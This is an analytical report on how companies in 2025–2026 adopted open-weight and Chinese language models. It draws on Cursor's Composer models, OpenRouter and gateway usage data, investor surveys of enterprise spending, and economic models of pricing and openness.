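Cursor measured these scores itself, except for Opus's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from that test's public leaderboard. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' own work. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench, and the instructions are much shorter. That makes it closer to real work, but it is also the test most similar to Composer 2's training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 with its own software, so Cursor's extra training may have added almost nothing there.

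The next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base model and has been evaluated outside Cursor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and second on cost per task. In Cursor's own comparison, it nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench (69.3 to 69.4) but trailed GPT-5.5 (82.7).

Cursor's training was far more expensive than the experiments with small models. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's own training made up 85% (Cursor's *Composer*). If the base, Kimi K2.5, cost as much to train as DeepSeek's V3, about $5.6 million, Cursor would have spent about $17 million on Composer 2 and $32 million on Composer 2.5. These are rough guesses, since Moonshot may have spent a very different amount on Kimi K2.5, but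 they suggest that matching frontier models in one field takes a large company's budget, even when the base is free.

### How the base model became public

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. Within hours, a developer who posts on X as Fynn recorded Cursor's requests and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". VentureBeat reports that Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Robinson confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving Kimi out had been a mistake.

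Moonshot sided with Cursor. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had at first met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence. The technical report, published later that month, names Kimi K2.5 throughout.

VentureBeat suggests two reasons for Cursor's silence about its base model. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion partly as an AI research company, and some customers worry about Chinese technology. Both reasons would apply to many other startups, most of which don't leave the model's name visible to customers.

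### Cursor under SpaceX

SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. In June it agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock, to get a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google (Fortune (2026)). The purchase closed on 14 August. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, after its Grok models (Ehsan (2026), *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*).

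Customers can still use other companies' models in Cursor, but only if those competitors are willing to sell access. OpenAI reportedly planned to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November, then extended it with no end date. SpaceX has not confirmed this. A coding tool with no model of its own would be in serious trouble if a supplier cut off its access. Kimi K2.5 gave Cursor a model of its own without the cost of training one from scratch.

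Cursor now needs an open-weight base less. It is using SpaceX's computers to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computing. Its customers depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic than they did in 2025, and more on SpaceX.

### Airbnb and the companies that keep quiet

Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service in 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg that the model was good, "fast and cheap", according to NPR. 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026) lists Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash among the American companies that use Chinese models in their services.

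Airbnb's example shows that a large company was willing to let an open-weight model deal with its customers, but not how much the company saved or whether customers got worse answers. The example may also be out of date, since a cheap closed model is now a real alternative for this kind of work.

NPR reports that many companies avoid publicising their use of Chinese models because the subject is politically sensitive. Many of them buy access through American hosts, which keeps their data in the United States and makes the model's origin easy to miss. Public accounts therefore probably understate how many companies use these models and make the typical switch look more successful than it is.

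### Companies that stayed with closed models

Comment.io, a startup building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, writes its software with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Co-founder Jon Gordner told NPR, when the company was only weeks old, that saving a few dollars on a model isn't worth it if the company then has to spend "two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes".

The formula for the cost of failures supports him. Two weeks of an engineer on $240,000 a year cost about $9,200. If Comment.io spends $1,000 a month on models, a 90% saving is $900 a month, so it would take ten months to recover that cost. Lindy, with a bill of several million dollars a year, could recover it in a day.

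Gordner's choice of models depends on price as well as quality. He pays less than the list price by using monthly subscriptions, which he says include tokens at a huge discount because Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to win customers. He doesn't expect the discount to last, and said Comment.io would start to evaluate Chinese and open-weight models when it ends.

In August 2026, SmartBear, which makes tools for software developers, was still deciding whether to use an open-weight model. Fitz Nowlan, its vice-president of AI and architecture, told Kulp that the company was "in the throes of that investigation" and would send some of its requests to one if the costs and benefits worked out. SmartBear had spent a year and a half finding out what AI could do for its products without worrying much about cost. It now had features worth keeping and wanted to know if it could deliver them for less.

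Besides price, Nowlan's reasons are that open-weight models can respond faster and reduce the risk that a supplier launches a competing product. He knows a Chinese model may be politically biased, but thinks this matters little for SmartBear's intended use, which is choosing the right tool at each step of a workflow.

Tanium, a security company, was testing Inkling, an American open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, and found it as good as closed models on some tasks. Its technology chief, Harman Kaur, told Kulp that Chinese models tend to perform better but that she didn't know if Tanium should offer them to customers. Smartsheet, which sells project management software, mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, said it might later send simple tasks to open-weight models.

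### Going back

Before settling on DeepSeek, Lindy tried Kimi K2.5, which did well when Lindy replayed past tasks but failed almost immediately with a small share of real users. Škvorc writes that one customer said the assistant seemed to have "had a brain surgery overnight". A model can do well on replayed tasks and still work in a way that customers dislike.

Cursor built Composer 2 on the same model. Cursor had changed the model's behaviour with a large amount of training, including rewards for communicating well, while Lindy used it with little more than new prompts. A startup that can't afford such training has to find a model that already suits its customers, and may have to try several.

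A company that moved a whole product to an open-weight model and then moved back would have little reason to say so, because it would be telling customers that their service had been worse for a while. Even if few companies report moving back, that is poor evidence that failures are rare.

A company could also return to closed models if they get cheaper. Crivello told CNBC that he would return if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. Anthropic's cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 4.5, still costs about twelve times as much as V4-Flash did in June, assuming two input tokens for each output token. But GPT-6 Luna costs only 25% more than V4-Flash did. If Luna writes emails as well as V4-Flash, a startup making Lindy's choice today could save nearly as much by moving from Anthropic to OpenAI.

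## Usage records and surveys of buyers

In the last full week of November 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace. In a September 2026 survey of American companies, open-weight models accounted for 4% of spending on models. Both figures are probably about right, but they cover different buyers and measure different things.

Usage records include companies that would never tell a journalist which model they use, but only if their requests or payments pass through one firm's system. Surveys can reach other buyers, but their results depend on who agrees to answer and on how well executives know what their engineers use.

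### Traffic on OpenRouter

Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter at three dates, in trillions of tokens. The four leading American labs here are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four labs | Everything else | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
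| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

DeepSeek released R1 on the first of these dates. A year later the four labs' share had fallen only two percentage points, so one cheap and capable reasoning model did little by itself to move developers away from them. Nearly all of the fall came in the next six months, when usage of the four labs' closed models grew almost threefold and usage of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) attributes the change to open-weight models becoming good enough to work as agents, which only a few labs' models could do well at the start of the year.

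The four labs still sold 39 times as many tokens through OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025, so most of the growth in the use of other models was new work rather than work customers moved from the four labs.

"Everything else" includes closed models from smaller companies. By OpenRouter's own count, open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026, and to 78% two weeks later. By then OpenRouter was processing 250 trillion tokens a week in total, about twice as many as in the whole year to November 2025.

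Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That share is probably a minimum. The four most-used Chinese models alone processed 103 trillion, so the 111 trillion seems to cover only the six Chinese models among the nine most popular. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion, which would leave 80 trillion for models outside the ranking. A year earlier, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine.

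One updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash accounted for 65 trillion tokens that week, 31% of the platform's total. The original V4.1-Flash accounted for another 15 trillion. Developers who left the frontier providers have therefore concentrated on one Chinese company's model. They are less dependent on DeepSeek than they would be on OpenAI, because other hosts offer the same weights, but they all rely on DeepSeek for the next version.

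Developers who use OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch models or hosts, because a marketplace is most useful to people who compare them. A company that only wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data leave out sales through model developers' own services and the big cloud platforms, as well as models that companies run themselves.

### What agents do to the count

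OpenRouter classifies its customers' access keys as human or agentic by how they are used. It scores each key from 0 to 1 on seven signals, such as the frequency of tool calls and the time between requests, and counts a key as agentic at 0.5 or above. The label describes a pattern of use, so a person may be closely supervising the activity on an agentic key.

Agentic keys accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, although they accounted for only 21% of requests. In October their requests averaged 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for human keys, and there were 112 turns per conversation instead of 6. Almost all of the agentic tokens were earlier text being processed again, since 99% were input.

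An agent rereads the whole conversation at each turn, as Kimi K3 did on its long business projects. A marketplace's token total therefore depends as much on how often agents reread their conversations as on how much work they do.

Agents have also moved to cheap models. In early January, a million tokens cost more on agentic keys than on human ones ($1.00 against $0.82). By the week of 9 November, the price was $0.12 on agentic keys and $0.41 on human keys. Cached input probably explains part of the drop, because OpenRouter's customers pay nearly eight times as much for an ordinary input token as for a cached one.

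Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. If they have 22% of the tokens, their average token costs about ten times as much as an open-weight one. Between early January and late November, total spending by paying customers grew 8.4-fold, while their token use grew 52-fold. Spending on closed models therefore grew at least sixfold, even if they accounted for all spending in January. Over the same period, they lost most of the tokens on OpenRouter, the marketplace where open weights do best.

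### Gateways and downloads

Companies increasingly send their requests to models through a gateway, which logs them. Two gateway sellers publish figures. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, found that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on its gateway in August 2026, their first majority (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The average price per token fell 23.2%.

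Databricks, which sells data software mostly to larger companies, runs the other usage index, which draws on anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). Open-weight models rose from 7.3% of Databricks' token traffic in July 2026 to 30.9% in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). GLM-5.3-Flash and V4.1-Flash both came out during those four months, and the timing suggests that cheap new models had a lot to do with the rise.

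The Databricks comparison counts only the models that Databricks hosts. Suppose a company sends 30 tokens to open-weight models hosted by Databricks, 40 to closed models hosted there and 30 through the gateway to Anthropic's own service. Open-weight models receive 30% of the company's tokens, but the Databricks comparison would put their share at 43% (30 of 70). Databricks also earns money from hosting open-weight models, and in November it published an article making the business case for them.

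Gateway records leave out companies that download a model and run it privately. Most such companies get their models from Hugging Face. Nolan cites a Hugging Face finding that Chinese labs released the leading open model, by both size and ability, in nearly every month of 2026. That finding covers what developers published, and businesses may have used other models. Download counts are only a rough guide to use, because a host can download V4.1-Flash once and serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated software test may download the same small model every time it runs.

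### What American businesses pay for

Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays invoices, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an AI user in any month when it pays for an AI product (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

Card payments don't show which model a business ran, so Ramp counts payments to model-serving platforms, which sell access to hundreds of open and closed models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the share of AI-buying businesses paying such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.4% in August, or 3.6% of all businesses in the data. Ramp thinks the figure for open-weight models is lower, since some customers of these platforms use only closed models. But the method probably misses businesses that run open weights on servers rented from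 a large cloud company, because those payments look like any other cloud bill.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) shows that businesses paying these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business. Their spending had risen 21% in a month. Of these businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and at least 82% paid both.

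These companies have added suppliers and kept their old ones, so they have alternatives if a frontier provider raises its prices or withdraws a model. This doesn't show how much of their work they could move. Businesses buying AI for the first time still choose the American model companies, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026).

Most of the savings in Ramp's data came from price cuts and cheaper models at the frontier providers. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices, and the growth in volume came from their mid-priced models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Some companies told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for all staff. In its first month, Claude Fable 5, the most capable model on sale in July, made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from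 Anthropic.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 44.8% of businesses were paying Anthropic by October and 40.6% were paying OpenAI. It also finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two companies' revenue from Ramp's customers. The share of firms that pay is a poor measure of revenue when spending is this concentrated. If a few dozen of the heaviest users moved half their work to open-weight models, Ramp's adoption figures would hardly change, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a large part of their income.

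Cheap models may gain most in customer service. Its share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects this kind of work to go to faster and cheaper models, which could be closed or open-weight.

### Menlo Ventures' survey

Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, publishes the most widely quoted survey of corporate AI buyers. For the 2026 edition, Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. Together they oversee more than $4 billion in AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

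Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts open-weight models at 19% of companies' token use and 4% of their spending on models. Average prices account for the difference. Companies paid about $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. For every 100 tokens, 19 are open-weight and 81 closed, so:

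open-weight share of spending = (0.19 × $0.13) ÷ (0.19 × $0.13 + 0.81 × $0.70) = 4.2%

The survey also shows that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the same year that their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Open-weight token use grew 22.5-fold in the year to September 2026, while the average price fell from $0.45 to $0.13, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026). Spending on open-weight models therefore grew about 6.5-fold. Since their share of spending still fell, spending on closed models must have grown about tenfold.

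Menlo estimates that by September companies were spending on AI at a rate of $177 billion a year, and that 69% of this went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, up from 50% a year earlier. The 69% includes spending on finished products as well as tokens. Two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, accounted for $24 billion, up from about $1 billion. Anthropic received 55% of company spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%.

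Chinese models accounted for 89% of spending on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi models had 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. Meta's Llama had the largest share of any American family, at 7%. Kimi leads in spending here while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter, partly because Kimi K3 costs 25 times as much per output token as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

Open weights take only 4% of model spending, so Chinese models, with 89% of that, take about 3.6% of the total. Not all of that money goes to China. When Cursor runs a version of Kimi on servers owned by Fireworks AI, an American host, Fireworks gets the hosting fee, though it may pass some of it on to Moonshot, Kimi's developer. Headlines in 观察者网 and 财联社 describe the 89% as money flowing to Chinese companies, which overstates what the developers earned.

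Few companies modify the models they use. Among people building AI products, 10% post-trained a model in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner. Thomson Reuters is still an exception in having post-trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen to review documents.

*Executive Summary*, an online digest of AI market data, reports from the 2025 edition that open models' share of enterprise use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, when Chinese models made up only 1%. The growth to 19% in 2026 therefore only returned the share to its 2024 level, with different models. With 400 respondents, a share of 19% would have a margin of error of about four points if every answer counted equally. The true margin is probably wider, because Menlo gives more weight to large users and a few of them can move the total.

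### Two investors and two leaders

Menlo invests in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a larger venture capital firm, invests in OpenAI. Each firm's survey found that the company it invests in was in the lead.

Menlo's December 2025 report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Seven weeks later, a16z's survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), put OpenAI's share at about 56%. In that survey, 78% of companies were using OpenAI's models in live products or operations, and 44% were using Anthropic's.

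Differences between the samples may explain much of this. Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and left out startups, including the AI coding startups that buy heavily from Anthropic. Tully and colleagues surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and also counted startups' applications. They asked what share of their work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's use, and checked the results against published accounts. These steps leave room for judgement, and readers can't check the weights.

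Ramp's payment records show that OpenAI had more paying businesses than Anthropic until April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). So a16z was right that OpenAI had more customers in January. Anthropic could still have earned more from APIs, because its customers use a lot of tokens for coding.

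Both firms have a reason to stress how well closed models are doing, and neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate the success of open-weight ones. Wang and colleagues disclose the investment in OpenAI near the top of their article and warn that the sample was not random and may over-represent advanced users. They report that more than a third of companies prefer closed models, mainly because those models improve so fast and because the companies have few AI specialists and trust the labs with their data. They also find that the total costs of open and closed models are converging. Of the companies surveyed, 81% were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year before.

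### The claim that 80% of startups use Chinese models

Articles and speeches about Chinese AI often state that 80% of American startups use Chinese models. The figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, whom The Economist quoted in August 2025. He put the chance that founders pitching the firm were using a Chinese model at 80%, but he was referring only to those building on open-source models. The estimate was his impression and had no survey behind it.

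If a quarter of startups build on open-weight models and 80% of those choose a Chinese one, then 20% of all startups use Chinese models, not 80%. Menlo's 89% can be misread in the same way, because it is 89% of a 4% share. The a16z survey of January 2026 can't confirm the claim because it excluded startups. Wang and colleagues say that startups "are frequently deploying fine-tuned open source models", but give no number.

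The claim may have become more accurate since Casado made it. Chinese models now dominate OpenRouter, a marketplace that many small developers use. But token counts don't show how many startups use the models, since a few companies running agents all day could produce most of the traffic.

### The $25 billion estimate

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in 2025 that buyers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by using open models more. They used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models processed about 80% of the tokens. According to Taboga's summary of the findings, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, while open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance.

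Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one cost less and did at least as well in tests. They calculated how much those customers would have saved on tokens by using the open model, then scaled the savings up from OpenRouter to the whole market.

The weakest step is scaling the saving up to the whole market. At the prices above, moving every closed token to an open model would cut the average bill by 85%, so Nagle and Yue's saving of $25 billion requires total spending of at least $29 billion. Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimated that companies spent $12.5 billion on model APIs in 2025. Nagle and Yue may have counted much that Menlo left out, but their estimate depends on how large they took the market to be.

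The market has since grown, so the same reasoning now gives a larger figure. Menlo's 19% share for open-weight models corresponds to about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, so closed models process roughly 12,400 trillion. Moving all of those tokens to open-weight models, at $0.13 per million instead of $0.70, would save about $85 billion a year. That is an upper limit, because it assumes open-weight models could do every job with the same number of tokens.

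Buyers may have good reasons to choose closed models despite the higher price. At Nagle and Yue's prices, a job of 100,000 tokens costs about 19 cents on a closed model and 2 cents on an open one. If the open model fails on one more job in a hundred, and each failure costs $20 to repair, the extra repairs average 20 cents per job, which is more than the roughly 17 cents saved. A model that reaches 90% of another's test scores could easily fail that much more often. Tests also measure only part of what a customer pays for. Taboga lists prompt libraries and test suites tuned to one model, tools that already have the right permissions, and a supplier that a hospital or bank can hold to a contract.

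Later changes on OpenRouter suggest that some buyers had not got round to switching. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from about 20% when Nagle and Yue collected their data to 78% in November 2026. Part of that rise came from better models and from new agent work that had never run on a closed model. But the share nearly quadrupled in little more than a year, so switching costs alone were not holding it down.

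### Why the shares range from 4% to 78%

| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Date | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Developers using a marketplace | Tokens | November 2026 | 78% |
| Vercel, via Kitson | Users of its gateway | Tokens | August 2026 | 56% |
| Databricks, via Blake | Organisations using models it hosts | Tokens | November 2026 | 30.9% |
| OpenRouter | Developers using a marketplace | Spending | 2026 | just over 25% |
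| Menlo Ventures | Nearly 400 US decision-makers | Tokens | September 2026 | 19% |
| Ramp | US businesses that buy AI | Businesses paying a model-serving platform | August 2026 | at most about 6.4%, by Ramp's estimate |
| Menlo Ventures | Nearly 400 US decision-makers | Spending | September 2026 | 4% |

On OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of spending is a third of their share of tokens. Among the companies in Menlo's data, it is about a fifth. Their share is about four times as large on OpenRouter as among Menlo's companies when measured by tokens, and about six times as large when measured by spending. These gaps come from differences between the two groups of customers. The dates also matter, because the open-weight share in Databricks' data quadrupled in four months.

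Agents widen the gap between a model's share of tokens and its share of users. If 50 employees at a company each send Claude 100 requests a day and one agent sends V4.1-Flash 1,000, then at OpenRouter's average request sizes the employees use 17.5 million tokens and the agent 86 million. Open-weight models account for 83% of the company's tokens, although every employee uses Claude. Ramp would record the company as a customer of Anthropic and, if it buys V4.1-Flash through a model-serving platform, as a user of that platform too.

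These samples don't isolate startups, because Menlo and a16z mostly question people at established companies and OpenRouter can't distinguish startups from hobbyists or large firms. The closest survey is ICONIQ's, from the second quarter of 2026, of executives whose companies build AI products. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026) sums up one result as "Open Source Is Now 40% of the App Layer", which could refer to companies, tokens or spending. If it means companies, 40% would be far above Ramp's 6.4% for American businesses in general. The difference would make sense, because a company selling an AI product pays for every token its customers use, so it has more to gain from a cheap model than a company buying a few subscriptions for its staff.

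## Economic models and stock-market reactions

Nvidia's share price fell 17.0% after DeepSeek released R1, and Zhipu's fell 35.1% after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In both cases investors had to guess which companies lose when another developer releases a strong open-weight model, a question economists have also studied. The answer matters to a startup because it pays for more than the model, and sellers of the other things it needs may be able to raise their prices.

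### Who gains when one part gets cheap

Suppose a customer pays $10 for a finished job: $5 goes to the model's developer, $2 to the owner of the accelerators and $3 to the startup that sells the product. Then another company publishes an equally good model, and the developer can no longer charge $5. If many startups sell the same product, competition pushes the price towards $5 and the customer keeps the saving. If accelerators are scarce, hosts bid against one another for them, and the accelerators' owners collect part of the saving. If customers would find it hard to leave the startup, it can still charge $10 and keep the saving.

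According to Taboga, a developer that releases a model's weights does not give away the software that connects the model to tools, the search systems that supply it with current information, the machines that serve it, or guarantees about uptime, security and data. Companies that already have these can still charge for them when the model is free.

Prices have behaved much as this reasoning predicts. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 inference hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores but accounted for less than 30% of tokens, so most customers were paying for something other than test scores.

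The market also became less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of sellers' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal sellers. Du found that this figure fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The fall may not last. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that cheap tokens let new sellers in but also give each seller more reason to lock in customers, so the market alternates between new entry and renewed concentration.

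### Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending

William Stanley Jevons argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and therefore more widely used (*Position*, 2026). Many people in the AI industry expect token use to grow in the same way as tokens become cheaper.

The effect of a price cut on total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, use grows 1.4-fold and total spending falls by 29%. If the elasticity is 1.5, use grows 2.8-fold and spending rises by 41%. Spending stays the same when the elasticity is exactly 1.

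Demirer and colleagues used daily differences in what hosts charged for the same model to estimate a short-run price elasticity just above 1. Some of that response came from customers moving between hosts, so total use probably responds less. They concluded that lower prices were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found overall demand responded weakly to price, although people used a few very cheap models for far more tasks than before.

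OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 are a more recent test. From 27 July to 14 August, customers on OpenRouter could use GPT-5.6 Luna and the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra at half price. OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, which brought the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose price did not change. At the full discounts, spending would have risen about 1.4-fold on Luna and 2.2-fold on Terra.

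Much of this was competition between models, since about three quarters of the share Luna and Terra gained came from other labs. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and a new model tends to gain users at any price. When the half-price offer ended, the price of both models doubled, yet customers used them 38% more over the next six days than during the offer. The elasticities these figures imply are therefore too high for the market as a whole.

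Over a longer period, companies find new uses for cheap tokens. Taboga cites Nvidia's revenue, which grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as the Jevons paradox in practice. This growth contradicts the January 2025 fear that efficient models would shrink demand for chips. But companies also bought those chips to train new models, so it isn't clear how much of the growth came from cheaper tokens.

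### Why a developer opens its model, and when it stops

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer's decision to publish its weights, and so give up something it could have sold, as a two-period game. In the first period, an incumbent developer supplies a model to a deployer, such as a startup, which adapts it into a product. In the second, an entrant offers a rival model and the deployer chooses between the two.

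The incumbent begins by setting a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness. Openness here means anything that makes the model easier to adapt, from good documentation for a closed model to downloadable weights with a generous licence. The deployer then chooses how much work to put into adapting the model. Better products get more use, so a single number, Q, stands for the work, the quality and the use:

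deployer's profit = (revenue per unit − fee) × Q − c × Q² ÷ (1 + openness)

The constant c sets how expensive adaptation is. A lower fee or more openness leads the deployer to do more work.

That work teaches the deployer how the incumbent's model behaves, which makes it cheaper to adapt its next version. Openness makes switching easier, because the deployer can reuse published tools and designs with the entrant's model. In the second period, first-period openness divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by (1 + openness), and experience divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's by (1 + k × Q), where k measures how much experience helps. Everything else is equal by then, so the deployer stays with the incumbent if k × Q is at least as large as openness.

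The table applies the formulas to the values that Xu and colleagues use in their charts: revenue of 5 per unit, c of 1, a fee of 2.5 or 0.5, and openness of up to 1.5.

| Value of experience (k) | Incumbent's best strategy | Fee | Openness | Deployer's work, first period | Deployer's work, second period | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant |
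| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | Incumbent |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | 12.9 | Incumbent |

When experience is worth little, the incumbent can't keep the deployer at a reasonable cost, so it opens the model fully, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave. When experience is worth more, the incumbent restricts openness to make leaving harder, and the deployer does much less with the model. When experience is worth a great deal, the incumbent charges little, so the deployer learns enough to stay even though the model is fairly open.

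A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer the low fee. With k at 0.26, the law would cut first-period work from 5.4 to 3.1 and raise second-period work only from 13.6 to 14.1, leaving society slightly worse off overall. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. In this example, it occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the maximum their analysis allows, which is a very small part of the range.

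They also consider what happens if the incumbent buys the deployer. The fee between them disappears, but the deployer can no longer choose a rival's model. The purchase benefits society if experience is valuable but can harm it otherwise. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is similar, except that Cursor's customers can still choose other companies' models.

The theory assumes that the incumbent controls both how open its model is and what people pay to use it. Xu and colleagues give Alibaba as their example, since it publishes its Qwen models and sells access to them on its own cloud. But under a licence that allows resale, other hosts can sell the same model for less, as dozens do with GLM-5.3-Flash. The theory better fits a closed provider, or Moonshot, whose licence for K3 restricts large resellers. It also assumes that the rival models are equally capable and that the deployer ignores the future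 when deciding how much work to do.

The assumption about experience matters most to a startup. If the deployer can use some of what it learned with the entrant's model, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the deployer, and the trap can disappear. Lindy could replay its old tasks on any new model and use software to rewrite its prompts, so it could carry over much of its experience. Many companies had not reached that stage. In data from Demirer and colleagues, about half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of those using several sent over 90% of their tokens to one.

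### A premium tier above a mass market

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) predicts that the market will split into an expensive tier of closed models and a cheap mass market of open-weight ones. Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, starts from a shortage of memory chips. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an accelerator's components.

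To write a token, an accelerator has to read the active parameters and the cache from memory. Matsuoka therefore measures cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data read:

cost per petabyte = hourly cost of hardware, power and staff ÷ petabytes read per hour

Nvidia's GB300 costs $55,000. Matsuoka adds 50% for the server and building and spreads the total over four years, or $2.35 an hour. Power and operations add $0.40 an hour. The chip reads about 15.8 petabytes an hour, at 17.4 cents per petabyte. An older H100 whose owner has already recovered its price costs only $0.32 an hour to run and reads 6 petabytes an hour, at 5.4 cents per petabyte. A newcomer pays 3.2 times as much per petabyte as a company with old chips. Matsuoka expects the gap to narrow to 1.9 times in 2027 and widen to between three and four times by 2030.

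Startups pay far more than 32 cents an hour for the old chips. The median rent in November was $3.92, twelve times as much. Some of the difference covers idle hours and machines not yet paid off, but while chips are scarce, their owners can keep much of the rest. Matsuoka also cites operating margins above 33% on open-weight tokens at the largest cloud companies. The companies that own the hardware have evidently taken part of what model developers gave up.

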